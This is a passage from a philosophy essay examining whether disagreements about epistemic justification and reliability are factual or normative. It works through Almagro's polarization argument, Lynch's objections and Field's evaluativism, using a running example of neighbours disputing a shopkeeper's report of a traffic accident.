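# Are Disputes over Epistemic Justification Ultimately Normative?

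## Justification, reliability, and disputes about facts or standards

A belief is epistemically justified when it meets the standards for being reasonably held. These standards concern knowledge and reasons for belief, so a belief can comfort its holder or show loyalty to friends without being justified in this sense. People often disagree about whether a belief is justified or whether a source deserves trust, and philosophers disagree about what these disputes are about. Some think they are about facts, while others think they are about the standards for judging beliefs, so that people could agree on everything else and still disagree about justification.

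This old question came up again in 2026 in a journal symposium on political polarization. Lynch (2026), in *Political Narratives and Concrete Democratic Hope*, insisted on asking whose political story is supported by reliable methods of inquiry. Almagro (2026), in *The Rise of Polarization Revisited*, granted that some methods are better than others but held that disputes about which are better are ultimately normative, meaning that they are about which standards to apply.

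Suppose a delivery van and a bicycle collide at a junction, and a shopkeeper writes a report saying that the van went through a red light. Two neighbours, Marta and Jonas, read the report. Marta says it is reasonable to believe the shopkeeper, and Jonas says it is not.

### Truth, justification and reliability

Whether the van went through on red is a question of truth, and the neighbours' opinions of the shopkeeper can't change the answer. Justification concerns whether Marta may reasonably believe that it did. Suppose the shopkeeper is careful and honest and had a clear view, but low sun made a green lamp look red. Marta's belief is then justified but false. Now suppose the van did run the light, and a third neighbour believes so only because his horoscope warned of reckless drivers. His belief is true but unjustified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*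 gives another example of a justified false belief. A physicist in the late 1700s, relying on Newton's arguments and the testimony of every colleague, could reasonably accept a theory that Einstein would later overturn.

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, explains why a belief can be justified but false, even if believers aim at truth. When we ask whether Marta's belief is justified, we are asking about her position, specifically whether her grounds made it likely that the van ran the light. She can have had good grounds and still be wrong. Alston also separates being justified from justifying. Marta might have excellent grounds for trusting the shopkeeper but be very bad at explaining them to Jonas. Their dispute is about whether her belief is justified, regardless of who argues better.

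Reliability is a property of sources and methods. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) takes it to be the tendency of a belief-forming process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A tendency shows only over many cases, so a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time may be wrong today, and an unreliable witness may be right. Goldman observes that our confidence in a belief's justification tends to rise and fall with reliability. We think better of someone's belief that he saw a mountain goat if he had a good look at 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far off, and close looks do go wrong less often. Goldman went on to explain justification by reliability, a theory now known as reliabilism. This is a substantive claim, because the meanings of "justification" and "reliability" don't settle whether it is true.

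### A term of appraisal

A descriptive judgement is about how things are, for example that the shopkeeper was standing at her window, or that eight of her ten earlier reports proved right. An evaluative judgement is about whether something is good or bad, better or worse, by some standard, for example that her report is good enough to believe. An epistemic norm is a rule or policy for what to believe, or how firmly, given certain evidence. One example, paraphrased from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology*, is "Trust your senses unless you have reason to doubt them." Another would be "Believe an eyewitness whose earlier reports proved right nine times in ten."

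Norms and evaluations are closely related but involve different kinds of failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005), someone who fails to meet a demand has done something impermissible, while someone who fails to realise a value has only done less well than possible. If Marta could have asked to see the traffic camera footage but didn't bother, her belief may be less than ideal but still permissible.

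Philosophers have long treated "justified" as a term of appraisal. Alston writes that calling a belief justified implies that holding it is satisfactory in some way, "in accord with the way things should be". Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, reaches the same view from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. He argues that belief is a psychological notion and truth belongs to semantics and metaphysics, so justification is the only distinctively epistemic ingredient, and it is plainly normative.

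Kim was replying to W. V. Quine, who had proposed that epistemologists stop trying to validate science and instead study how people get from sensory stimulation to theories. Kim thought this abandoned the subject of epistemology. A psychologist might explain completely why Marta trusts the shopkeeper (a friendly manner, years of small talk), and Jonas could accept the whole explanation and still ask whether she ought to.

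The appraisal may still depend on the facts. Goldman agrees that "justified" is evaluative, but he looks for the conditions of justification in wholly non-epistemic terms, such as belief, truth and cause. He models this on ethics, where utilitarians give a condition for the ethical term "right" that contains no ethical terms. They say that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative. Kim thinks that criteria of justified belief have to take this form, since otherwise we explain one appraisal by another.

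"Evaluative" also has a stronger sense that is easy to slip into. Villanueva (2026), in *A Plea For Neutrality*, describes evaluative considerations, as Almagro's book treats them, as ones that reflect a clash of standards and that no agreed set of facts can settle once and for all. If "justified" is evaluative in that sense, facts cannot settle a dispute about justification. This doesn't follow if "justified" is evaluative only in the sense that it appraises by some standard. Nearly everybody accepts this weaker sense, so an argument that starts from common ground has to start there. Even then, philosophers disagree about norms, since some accept that "justified" evaluates a belief but deny that its function is to guide anyone in what to believe.

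### Justified by one's own lights, or in fact

Lynch warns that "rational" and "justified" are slippery words. He calls a belief subjectively justified when the holder's own experience, other beliefs and evidence (as the holder understands it) support it. A belief is objectively justified when it is supported by methods of inquiry that do in fact lead to truth, whatever the holder thinks of them. If Marta has dealt with the shopkeeper for years and never caught her in a mistake, while Jonas has twice heard her misdescribe things they both saw, each may be subjectively justified. Lynch thinks it uncontroversial that two people can be equally justified in this sense in holding opposite beliefs.

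Alston uses the example of a host's obligation to make a guest feel welcome to distinguish three standards. By an objective standard, the host meets the obligation only if the guest does feel welcome. By a subjective standard, he need only do what he believes will work, however silly. By a standard between these, he must do what he has good reason to think will work. Alston argues that this middle standard is the one that matches our idea of being free from blame.

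However, a person can be blameless in holding a belief without having good grounds for it. Someone raised in an isolated community that treats tradition as authoritative, who never meets any reason to doubt it, does nothing wrong in believing what the elders say. The tradition may still be a terrible reason for the belief. In *Reliabilism*, a set of lecture notes on a later paper of Goldman's, Mattey recounts a similar case, in which a member of a pre-scientific culture makes a prediction by astrology, a method everyone around him approves of. Some of us want to call his belief justified because he has no means of finding the flaw in the method, while others want to deny that it is justified because the method is bad. Goldman's solution was to distinguish weak justification, which the astrologer has, from strong justification, which he lacks.

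Some disputes end once it is clear that the two sides mean different things by "justified." If Marta means that she is not at fault given what she knows, and Jonas means that the shopkeeper is bad at observing traffic lights, they can both be right. Alston makes the general point that people can disagree about what it takes to be justified only if they are using the same concept. Only disputes that remain after both sides clarify what they mean are worth worrying about.

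"Believe what your own evidence supports" could be an objective norm, in the sense that it binds everyone whatever they think of it, and still make each person's justification depend on what evidence that person happens to have. Littlejohn, in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, notes that philosophers mostly regard objective norms as harmless and an objective account of justification as hopeless. He argues that we must accept both or neither, because justification is simply conformity to norms. His objective account is also stricter than Lynch's, because it makes justification depend on the accuracy of the belief itself, not just on the method. Spohn (2018), in *Epistemic justification*, argues that we cannot presuppose objective standards because of scepticism about induction, the doubt whether past cases give any reason to expect the same of future ones. On his view, we have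 to begin with reasons relative to a subject and work towards more objective ones, with no guarantee of complete success.

### What Marta and Jonas might be disagreeing about

Suppose the neighbours both have objective justification in mind and still disagree. They may differ about what the shopkeeper did, such as whether she was at the window or in the storeroom when the van came through. They may also differ about whether "I saw it was red" means that she watched the van cross the line or that she looked up at the noise and saw a red lamp. They can ask her about either point.

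Or they may disagree about her record. Suppose she has reported on ten earlier accidents at the junction. Jonas thinks the camera footage confirmed five of her reports, and Marta thinks it confirmed eight. Someone can count, but they would have to choose which reports to include, such as only those about traffic accidents or only those made from the same window.

Suppose Jonas now concedes that the figure is eight out of ten, but wants nine before he takes anything on one person's word. More film of the old accidents would not settle the matter, since he already accepts what the film shows. Goldman says we shouldn't expect a precise answer to how reliable is reliable enough, because our ordinary conception of justification is vague on this point. Ordinary usage doesn't require perfect reliability, but it specifies little beyond that. Vagueness may well explain a dispute over eight and nine,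 but it does much less to explain one between a person who believes any stranger and a person who demands certainty.

The disagreement may have a more systematic source than vagueness. Alston defines the epistemic point of view by the aim of maximising truth and minimising falsity in a large body of beliefs. (The body has to be large because otherwise the safest policy would be to believe only what is obvious.) He leaves open how to weigh gaining truth against avoiding falsity. Suppose a witness is right in a proportion *r* of cases, a true belief has a value of 1, and a false belief has a value of −*w*. Believing every report then has an average value of *r* − (1 − *r*)*w*, while suspending judgement has a value of 0, so believing is the better policy when *r* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If Marta thinks an error is twice as bad as a truth is good, her threshold is two thirds, and a record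 of eight in ten meets it. If Jonas thinks an error is nine times as bad, his threshold is nine tenths, and the same record falls short.

The neighbours could still disagree if they stopped talking about belief and were simply 80 per cent confident, though this would help and may be the best thing for them to do. They could differ over whether ten reports are enough to fix that figure, and over whether 80 per cent confidence entitles anyone to say flatly that the van ran the light. If they insist on their two thresholds, the arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, because it converts a weight into a threshold without showing which weight is right. The remaining question is whether there is a fact about which weight is right.

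### Normative, relative, not factual

Everyone can agree that calling a belief "justified" evaluates it. Philosophers disagree about whether any facts make such an evaluation correct, whether those facts depend on a perspective, and whether finding them could end the dispute. A perspective here is the point of view from which someone judges, including their social position, experience, and standards.

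Whether empirical methods can settle disputes about knowledge depends on whether epistemic terms reduce to factual ones, as Alston (1978) explains in *Meta-Ethics and Meta-Epistemology*. If they do reduce, say to terms about causes and reliable mechanisms, observation and experiment can in principle establish who knows what. If they contain an evaluative element that does not reduce, we must recognise some cases of justified belief, or some principles about it, directly before investigation can begin. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm accepted this and began from the things we already take ourselves to know. He still thought there was a truth of the matter, but that the ordinary methods of empirical science could not supply all of it.

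Calling a judgement normative, calling it relative and calling it not factual are three different claims, though arguments on this subject often move from one to the next as if each followed from the last. A normative judgement is one that bears on what someone may or ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) describes Terence Cuneo's view that there are facts of this sort. On this view, compelling evidence gives you a reason to believe, whether or not you care about the truth.

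If justification is relative, it holds only according to some epistemic system, a connected set of epistemic norms that a person or community follows. Claims about justification can still be factual. "By the nine-in-ten rule, Marta should not believe the shopkeeper" is true, and Marta can agree with it. For this reason, John MacFarlane and Crispin Wright have complained that a relativism that only adds the system to the claim is not very relativist. MacFarlane defends a stronger version, in which the truth of the claim varies with the standards of whoever assesses it.

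A judgement is non-factual if there is no fact for it to state. Hartry Field, writing about the justification of logic, called justification "a matter of policy rather than fact". Error theorists also deny that there are epistemic facts, but they think our claims about reasons for belief are meant to state such facts and fail to. Jonas Olson, an error theorist, can still accept that if you want the truth about something, you have a reason to follow the evidence, but he rejects reasons that hold regardless of what you want.

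Dependence on a perspective does not distinguish evaluative claims from descriptive ones either. Almagro thinks descriptive claims also depend on perspectives, perhaps in a more stable and widely shared way, and can still be objective.

Almagro holds that disputes about justification are ultimately normative, so facts alone may not settle them, but he denies that all perspectives are equally good. Field, an evaluativist, holds that to call a belief justified is to evaluate it by norms that are neither correct nor incorrect, although some norms serve given goals better than others. Epistemic relativists hold that beliefs are justified only relative to an epistemic system, and that no fact privileges one system over the others. Epistemic realists hold that there are facts about what is justified that do not depend on anyone's norms or attitudes. Reliabilists who are realists add that these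 facts concern how often a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

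## The claim that such disputes are ultimately normative

Almagro came to his claim about justification through politics. In 2018 he went home to Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, for a family meeting. His relatives had always been generous to immigrants, and he had assumed that they leaned left. There he heard them defend the views of Spain's far right, and in Lynch's retelling, one of them planned to vote for the far-right party Vox. Yet they still worked with charities and helped people in need.

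In a post about his book *The Rise of Polarization* (2025), Almagro writes that he once felt that reason could not get through to some people. But his own beliefs had not come from reasoning either. As a young man he thought all politicians were the same. He could have given reasons, but he believed it because it seemed obvious given how he lived, and he stopped believing it after years of living and talking with people who saw things differently. In the book he argues that citizens in general are not bad at thinking, and it can be rational for them to embrace divisive political stories.

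*The Rise of Polarization* concerns affective polarization, the growing hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On the usual account, people identify with a party, come to dislike the other side and stop caring about reasons. In *Précis of The Rise of Polarization*, Almagro (2026) thinks this account leaves out political narratives and people's confidence in them. Someone who rates the other party at 5 may be expressing confidence in her own side's narrative as well as reporting a feeling.

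Almagro thinks her confidence is often reasonable. He holds that two people can have the same information about a proposition and give it quite different probabilities without either being irrational, for instance because they weigh the evidence differently. In *Philosophy as Resistance*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he adds that we may have good reason to trust an idea because it fits our experience or our other beliefs, or because it comes from people who care about us. These reasons are not equally good. People who care about us have a motive to be honest with us, but that doesn't mean they know anything special about crime rates. Still, everybody relies on such reasons, so it would be odd to call only our opponents irrational for doing so.

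### What a narrative is, and whether anyone can believe one

For Almagro, a narrative is a framework that lets people see certain events in a certain light. It reorganises facts, whereas an ordinary statement describes them. Suppose that over two years the junction where the van hit the bicycle has had ten collisions, a new cycle lane and a new parcel depot. One resident tells this as the story of a company that pushes its drivers too hard, and another as the story of a council that gave the road to cyclists who ignore the lights. They may accept the same events, but they blame different people and want different things done.

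These residents could easily agree on the facts and still disagree. Almagro's own examples of political narratives are less clear cases of this. They include the myth of an immigrant invasion and the denial of climate change, and someone who denies climate change is wrong about a fact. Lynch reads Almagro as saying that such a narrative is neither true nor false, but is dangerous because it makes sense of false claims and leads people to act on them.

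Lynch objects that if narratives are neither true nor false, nobody can believe one, because to believe something is to take a proposition to be true. Someone could still appreciate a narrative, act in accordance with it or turn away from it. But Almagro says that people have more or less credence in narratives. Philosophers usually understand credence, or degree of belief, as the probability that someone gives to a proposition's being true, and here there seems to be no proposition.

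Lynch finds a possible reply in the book, where Almagro connects credence with the core ideas of a narrative. The residents could then be more or less sure that the depot's drivers speed, or that cyclists ignore the lights. However, believing a narrative would then be much like believing anything else, and a week of speed measurements would be directly relevant to it. Lynch also thinks that people who deny climate change believe false propositions without evidence, and that an account of narratives should allow us to call this a failure of reason.

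In his reply, Almagro says that narratives can be true and that people can believe them. He had compared narratives to what language can show but not say, a distinction from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. He explains that he meant only that narratives do more than represent states of affairs. We say that some people believe the narrative that free speech is under threat, and we argue about which narrative is right. Almagro wants to know what we are doing when we say these things.

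His answer is that to believe a narrative is to act in accordance with it. Someone who believes that free speech is under threat will tend to bring this up when it seems relevant and to give reasons for it. She may sympathize with parties that say the same. If her credence is high, she may base her vote on the narrative or refuse to listen to people who reject it.

This is a reasonable account of what it is to believe a narrative, and it answers Lynch's complaint that narratives are the wrong sort of thing to believe. It does much less to explain what makes a narrative true. People do call narratives true, but they also call friends true without meaning that a friend is a proposition. Almagro says that claims about narratives work differently from claims about states of affairs, but he doesn't say how we would find out that a claim about a narrative was false.

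### Deciding what someone believes

Nobody acts on everything that follows from what they believe. So Almagro says that believing something means acting in accordance with it in some relevant settings, and someone has to judge which settings are relevant. To fill in his example of a politician, suppose she argues in public that a lower speed limit at the junction would save lives, but tells us in private that she doesn't believe it. We conclude that she doesn't, because the private setting seems to be the one that counts. Then we learn that when she drives her own children, which is also a private setting, she keeps to the lower limit and tells them that it saves lives. This gives us reason to doubt our conclusion. Almagro thinks that which setting counts depends at least partly on the perspective of whoever is judging. Some perspectives may be better than others for a given aim, but he takes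 the choice between them to be normative, so he calls ascribing a belief an evaluative act.

The idea goes back to Almagro's doctoral thesis at the University of Granada, *Seeing Hate from Afar*, which he wrote under the name Almagro Holgado. In it he imagines two people who disagree about what a third believes. If one of them has missed something the third person did, they can easily settle the matter. But one may give more weight to what she says, and the other to her actions and facial expressions. They then disagree about what would make it true that she has the belief.

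*Not Expressivist Enough*, a paper on disagreement about belief, develops the point with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Sam, an art critic, promotes his son's paintings and sincerely says that they are good. But he doesn't usually promote this kind of art, and he judges similar work by other painters differently. One interpreter looks for coherence in Sam's behaviour and concludes that he doesn't believe the paintings are good and is deceiving himself. Another takes Sam's sincere word as decisive. Each can accept every fact the other mentions, and even that the other's standard leads to the other's verdict, and still say, "Yes, but does he believe it?"

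Psychiatrists and philosophers have a real dispute of this kind about people with Cotard's delusion, who say that they are dead. Some experts ascribe the belief to them because they say it with conviction and sometimes act on it, for example by asking to go to a morgue. Others do not, because the supposed belief doesn't respond to evidence or fit with the rest of what the patient thinks. The two sides may still agree about the patient's behaviour and medical history.

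*Not Expressivist Enough* offers a conditional argument. Epistemic expressivists hold that to say someone knows something is partly to endorse the norms by which she counts as knowing it. They point out that disputes about knowledge can continue after both sides have stated their norms. Disputes about belief can too, so anyone persuaded by this point about knowledge should also accept it about belief. The argument has no force for someone who rejects expressivism about knowledge.

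The argument matters for justification because nobody can have a justified belief without having the belief. If ascribing a belief to Marta is already an evaluation, then "By the nine-in-ten rule, Marta's belief about the van is justified" is not a purely factual claim, even though it looks like one because it names its standard.

However, the interpreters may just be using "believes" for different states of mind. The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes people who won't drink from a sterilised bedpan although they know it is clean. She says they believe it is clean but have an "alief" that it is dirty, which is a gut response that evidence doesn't change. *Not Expressivist Enough* replies with the case of Louise, who keeps making xenophobic jokes while sincerely rejecting xenophobia. Her jokes may belong to a pattern too widespread, and too involved in her reasoning, to be just a gut response.

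This reply works better for Louise than for Sam. If we agree that Sam sincerely calls the paintings good but doesn't treat them as he treats other good paintings, it's hard to see what the interpreters could still disagree about except how to use the word "believes". The dispute about Louise involves more than that, because someone who says she has xenophobic beliefs blames her in a way that someone who says she has a thoughtless habit does not. So it's plausible that some ascriptions of belief are evaluative. It's less plausible that all of them are, including "Marta believes the van ran the light" when Marta says that it did and acts accordingly.

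### The argument about justification

Lynch's other concern is that even when two people are equally justified, from their own perspectives, in accepting conflicting narratives, we can still ask whose narrative reliable methods support. Almagro agrees that we talk this way. On his reading, when we say that a narrative is reasonable from someone's perspective but not objectively, we are saying that we don't take her perspective to be the appropriate one. If Jonas says that it's reasonable "for Marta" to trust the shopkeeper but not really reasonable, he is refusing to judge the shopkeeper as Marta does.

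Almagro's argument, which he gives in a few sentences, has these steps:

1. People judge from perspectives which methods are reliable and which narratives are true, and people with different perspectives may judge differently.
2. Some perspectives are epistemically better than others for particular purposes.
3. Which perspective is better is a normative matter.
4. So it is possible that no purely factual consideration will settle which is better.

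He credits the second step to Hartry Field, who develops the idea more fully in his evaluativism. He concludes that the dispute is "ultimately normative in character", because judgements of justification are evaluative.

The fourth step is only that facts *may* fail to settle the matter. They may still often settle it, as they do in an example from Almagro Holgado. In the film *Sully*, an airline pilot whose engines have failed lands on the Hudson River, and he and his company disagree about whether he should have done something else. The argument ends when pilots try the flight in simulators and fail to reach the nearest airport. The facts could end it because both sides already agreed that the pilot should have tried for the airport only if he could get there. So facts can settle a normative dispute like this one, provided that the parties share enough of their standards.

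Almagro also denies that all perspectives are equally good. He accepts Lynch's point that one method of inquiry can be objectively better than another, and he thinks a narrative comes closer to the truth when better methods support it. But he denies that anyone can make these judgements from no perspective at all. He thinks people who claim to do so usually present a privileged perspective as if it were everyone's. Villanueva, who has much in common with him, objects that some facts don't depend on who is assessing them.

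### Objective but not neutral

Almagro argues that we can judge objectively even if we always judge from a perspective. He relies on the philosopher Alice Crary's distinction between depending on subjects and being non-objective, on which something can depend on subjects and still be objective.

Crary (2019), in *Objectivity*, starts from a concept that she takes to be common in philosophy, on which a feature of the world is objective if any thinker who fails to notice it is missing something, whatever her culture, period or temperament. Philosophers usually add that nothing subjective can be objective. This would be a truism if "subjective" just meant "non-objective", but they use the word for qualities that we can't explain without mentioning their effects on subjects. Greenness is one, because to be green is to be the kind of thing that looks green to suitably equipped people in suitable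 conditions. Yet a person who can't tell green from red is missing something about a traffic light. Crary concludes that some subjective qualities may be fully objective. She calls the conception of objectivity that allows this "wider" and the one that rules it out "narrower".

Defenders of the narrower conception, such as Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, think we get closer to how things really are by stepping back from our own senses and feelings. They rely on a comparison with sight. A plate looks oval from the side, and we find out its shape by correcting for where we are standing. Crary thinks the comparison gives this idea very weak support, because we correct for an angle by comparing it with other angles using known laws, and we have no similar way to correct for our whole way of perceiving and thinking.

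She supports this with Wittgenstein's example of a child learning to count in twos, who writes the even numbers correctly up to 1,000 but might then go on with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. If we have to ignore the child's own sense of what is correct and look only at what she writes, we always have a finite list. We can then never rule out that she will go on differently, so we can never establish that she has understood. Even simple arithmetic therefore depends on our sense of how to go on, though most of us would not infer from this that sums are a matter of opinion.

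Crary claims only that subject-dependent features may be objective, and leaves open which of them are. Almagro can therefore use her argument to show that a judgement of reliability may be both perspective-dependent and objective, but not that facts may fail to settle disputes about reliability. The concept of objectivity she starts from makes this harder to show. If being bad guides to traffic accidents is an objective feature of horoscopes, then a neighbour who trusts his horoscope is missing something, whatever his perspective.

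Almagro also draws support from standpoint epistemology, which holds that what people can know depends partly on their social position. He thinks, for example, that people can properly recognise sexual harassment only from a certain perspective. Suppose a manager makes remarks that he considers friendly. An employee who has heard many such remarks, and who knows what happened to the last colleague who complained, can recognise them as harassment while the manager can't.

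It doesn't follow that the fact itself depends on a perspective, and Almagro doesn't say that it does. The manager was harassing her before anyone recognised it. Her experience is like the training that allows a radiologist to see a tumour where other people see a grey smudge, and the tumour is there with or without the training. Crary reports a similar finding by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. In the early twentieth century, some scientists began to rely on trained judgement instead of methods that excluded the observer's influence, because they wanted to be more accurate.

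But if the employee is better placed to recognise harassment, that looks like a fact too, and there could be evidence for it, such as emails or later admissions confirming the cases she picked out. Almagro could reply that we can't confirm the cases without a standard for what counts as harassment, and that "harassment" is a term of condemnation as well as description. Both points are fair, but the example then shows that a partly evaluative judgement can be objectively correct, as epistemic realists say judgements of justification can be. It doesn't show that the facts may fail to settle a dispute.

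### Tests for evaluative talk

Almagro's conclusion also depends on the claim that judgements of justification are evaluative. Philosophers at Granada have collected tests for telling evaluative from descriptive talk, which Almagro Holgado discusses in his thesis. He warns that words alone are not a reliable way to tell the two apart. For example, someone who calls a woman a good pianist may be reporting only that she can play pieces of a certain difficulty, and "According to Christian standards, abortion is wrong" may only describe Christian standards.

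Several of the tests, some of them from the philosophers Soria and Stojanovic, concern what we can sensibly add to a statement or say in reply to it. The table gives Almagro Holgado's verdicts on two kinds of claim about a song, and the last column shows the same tests applied to the shopkeeper.

| Test | "The song is amazing" | "The song came out in 2018" | "The shopkeeper is reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
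| Can the speaker add "although I don't plan to listen to it" (or "to rely on her")? | Yes, the contrast makes sense | No, it sounds odd | Yes, the contrast makes sense |
| Can a listener ask "How do you know?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a listener reply "That's a lie"? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the claim come in degrees? | Yes | No | Yes |

So the results for reliability are mixed, and those suggesting that it is evaluative are weak. "She was right eight times out of ten, although I don't plan to rely on her" also contains a clear contrast, but its first half is a plain count. We notice the contrast because we expect people to rely on witnesses who are usually right. Height comes in degrees without being an evaluation. Almagro Holgado himself treats degrees as only a clue and grants that the tests don't work in every case. Together, the tests are good evidence that praising a song differs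 from dating it, but they don't clearly show that "reliable" is evaluative.

Allan Gibbard's "What's at issue" test is more useful here. Suppose someone proposes that "good" just means "desired". Hedda says that only pleasure is good, and Désiré disagrees. If the proposal were right, Désiré could express the disagreement by saying that things other than pleasure are desired. But Hedda can accept that, so they must have been disagreeing about something else.

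Suppose that "reliable enough to believe" just means "right at least eight times in ten". Jonas accepts that the shopkeeper is right eight times in ten, but says that she is not reliable enough to believe. By this definition he would be contradicting himself, and he isn't, so the two phrases don't mean the same thing. But if Jonas accepts that she is right more often than another witness who watched the same junction in the same light, he can hardly deny that she is the more reliable of the two. The evaluative element therefore seems to lie in the word "enough".

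But two phrases can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. Someone could accept that the glass contains water and wrongly deny that it contains H2O. So the test can't rule out that there is a fact about how reliable is reliable enough, and that Jonas is wrong about it.

Another test is whether a speaker can fully take a remark back. Almagro Holgado imagines a teacher, Antón, who sincerely defends the equality of all people's intelligence but blurts out that Andalusian students never write essays as good as those of students from the north of Spain. He is ashamed and says that the remark was false. Almagro Holgado thinks this doesn't completely undo the remark, because it expressed an attitude that Antón can't get rid of by calling a sentence false. Suppose Marta calls Jonas's doubts unjustified, then takes it back when she learns that he has twice heard the shopkeeper misdescribe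 things they both saw. Her retraction seems to undo the remark almost completely, so by this test it was closer to a description.

The last test concerns how people disagree, and it fits Almagro's later argument best. If he and his partner disagree about when a song came out, they can look it up, because they agree on what would settle the question. If he finds the song gorgeous and she finds it torture, they may have no such agreement. Almagro calls their disagreement evaluative if they keep arguing about the song, and normative if they turn to how one ought to judge songs. He adds that either kind may be possible to settle, and that neither implies that both sides are right. By this test, the argument over whether camera footage confirmed five or eight of the shopkeeper's reports is factual. The argument over whether eight out of ten is enough is evaluative, and it becomes normative when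 the neighbours discuss where the threshold should be.

### From perspectives to norms

The third step of Almagro's argument, the claim that it is a normative matter which perspective is better, doesn't follow from the first. A nurse and a patient may disagree about which of two thermometers is more accurate. Each judges from a perspective shaped by her own habits and experience, but their dispute is still about the thermometers. Almagro can't easily deny this, since he thinks that descriptive claims depend on perspectives too. If dependence on a perspective made a dispute normative, every dispute would be normative, and he would lose the distinction between description and evaluation that much of his book relies on.

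The second step helps him more. Some perspectives are better than others *for particular purposes*, and people can disagree about purposes. A town planner who wants to know which junctions are dangerous may accept reports that a court would reject, because the court is much more worried about a false accusation. They have different thresholds for accepting reports, and it isn't obvious that any measurement of the witnesses would show that either is wrong.

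Once the purpose is fixed, however, which method serves it better looks like a factual question. Lynch fixes the purpose when he asks which methods lead to truth, so Almagro needs a disagreement that remains among people who all want the truth. Such people may still disagree about how to weigh the risk of error against the risk of missing a truth. That disagreement is narrower than one about whether methods are reliable at all, and it gives little support to someone whose method is usually wrong.

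Almagro could reply that we can't count a method's successes without using some method to tell successes from failures, and that people who disagree about methods may disagree about this one too. This is a serious difficulty for finding out which method is better, but it would take a further argument to show that there is nothing to find out, just as it would in the case of the manager who can't recognise harassment.

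His remark that judgements of justification are "evaluative in nature" doesn't supply that argument. Nearly everyone agrees with it in the weak sense of "evaluative", including people who think that facts settle which beliefs are justified. If he means the strong sense, on which no agreed facts could settle such a judgement, he is assuming what he is trying to show.

His claim that it is *possible* that facts won't settle the matter is easier to defend. It needs only one case, and Marta and Jonas provide one if there is no fact about how much worse an error is than a missed truth. The claim that disputes over political narratives are ultimately normative needs more evidence, because it means that something like this underlies those disputes. People who argue about whether free speech is under threat often disagree about how many speakers have lost jobs or faced charges, and about what those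 speakers actually said. They would have to agree on all that before the only question left was how many such cases make a threat.

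## Evaluativism: justification as appraisal by norms

Almagro borrows from Hartry Field the idea that some perspectives are better than others for particular purposes. Field, in *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), also argues that the norms by which we call a belief justified are neither correct nor incorrect. If Field is right, then once Marta and Jonas disagree about the shopkeeper only over how much reliability is enough, neither of them is missing a fact.

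Field works mainly on logic, truth and the philosophy of mathematics. Koons's (2003) review of his collected papers, *Truth and the Absence of Fact, by Hartry Field*, describes how Field moved over twenty-five years from an extreme realism to anti-realism. When Field writes about justification, he usually says "reasonable" instead of "justified", because "justified" sometimes means that something serves as a justification for the belief. Marta may be reasonable in trusting her eyes even if she has no justification to offer for trusting them. Field thinks people often go wrong in epistemology by shifting from one meaning to the other.

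### Why Field rejects facts about justification

Some philosophers seem to think of justification as something that beliefs contain, as an engine contains oil. Field calls it "justificatory fluid". He uses "dipstick model" for the view that this fluid exists and that a single standard, or at least a most privileged one, measures how much of it a belief has.

Field worries that the world as science describes it seems to have no room for facts about what people ought to believe. If there were such facts, it is hard to see how we could find out about them. Paul Benacerraf raised a similar difficulty about numbers, but Field thinks it is worse here because people disagree much more about norms than about mathematics. These facts would also have to be able to move us to reason in a certain way, which ordinary facts don't seem to do by themselves. Learning that the shopkeeper was right eight times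 in ten will change Marta's mind only if she is already inclined to trust people with such records.

Field also objects on moral grounds that a realist who bases her moral preferences on her beliefs about the moral facts has to accept some unpleasant conditional preferences, such as preferring that people kick dogs for fun if the facts turn out to favour it. He finds these preferences objectionable even if she would drop them on becoming an anti-realist. The objection is weaker when applied to standards of evidence, since it isn't shocking to be ready to change them if they turn out to be mistaken.

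A reliabilist can answer the other worries fairly easily, because how often a method leads to truth is a natural fact that we can investigate. But Carter and Chrisman (2011), in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Incompatible with Inquiry?*, report an argument of Field's that applies to reliabilists too. When we judge whether a belief is justified well enough to count as knowledge, we use competing standards, including reliability and power. A method is powerful if it yields many true beliefs, and the most reliable methods are often too cautious to be very powerful. Field thinks that no fact determines how to weigh the two standards. A realist can reply that there is a fact about the right weights that we haven't found. Field must then rely on his worries about what such a fact would be and how we could know it.

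### Norms as policies

Field's positive view owes a great deal to Allan Gibbard, who asks what someone is doing in judging that a thing is good or rational, rather than what "good" or "rational" stands for. In 1990 Gibbard answered with norm expressivism, the view that to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. He later came to treat such norms as plans. Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023), in *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*, illustrate this with his account of knowledge, on which someone who says that Mary knows it is raining expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgement about the rain.

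Field also treats norms as policies. "Don't overtake near a school" can be a wise policy or a pointless one, but it can't be true or false. This lets him distinguish the policies people follow from the policies they approve of. Jonas might approve of ignoring gossip and still believe most of the gossip he hears.

A policy for belief need not be written down. Field thinks it reasonable to say that a person follows a rule if she mostly behaves as it requires, would do so in a decent range of other circumstances, and tends to approve of behaviour that fits the rule and disapprove of behaviour that violates it. As he says, this is vague, so there may be no exact answer about which rules Marta follows.

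### Worlds and norms

To work out whether a claim of justification is true, we need to know how things are and which norm to apply. Field therefore evaluates such claims at a pair consisting of a possible world (a complete way that things might be) and a norm. The truth of "The shopkeeper's record is good" depends only on the world, while the truth of "Marta is justified in believing her" also depends on the norm. Gibbard had already used such pairs in his 1990 book.

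A norm may permit a belief without demanding it. Relative to such a norm, "Marta should believe the report" and "Marta should refrain from believing it" are both false. In the following example, "justified" means "permitted to believe", and I will not count a permission as a demand.

Suppose Petra has just moved to the street. She reads the shopkeeper's report about the van and believes it, knowing nothing else about the shopkeeper. Marta and Jonas are discussing whether Petra is justified. Neither has checked the shopkeeper's record, and both think it is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3.

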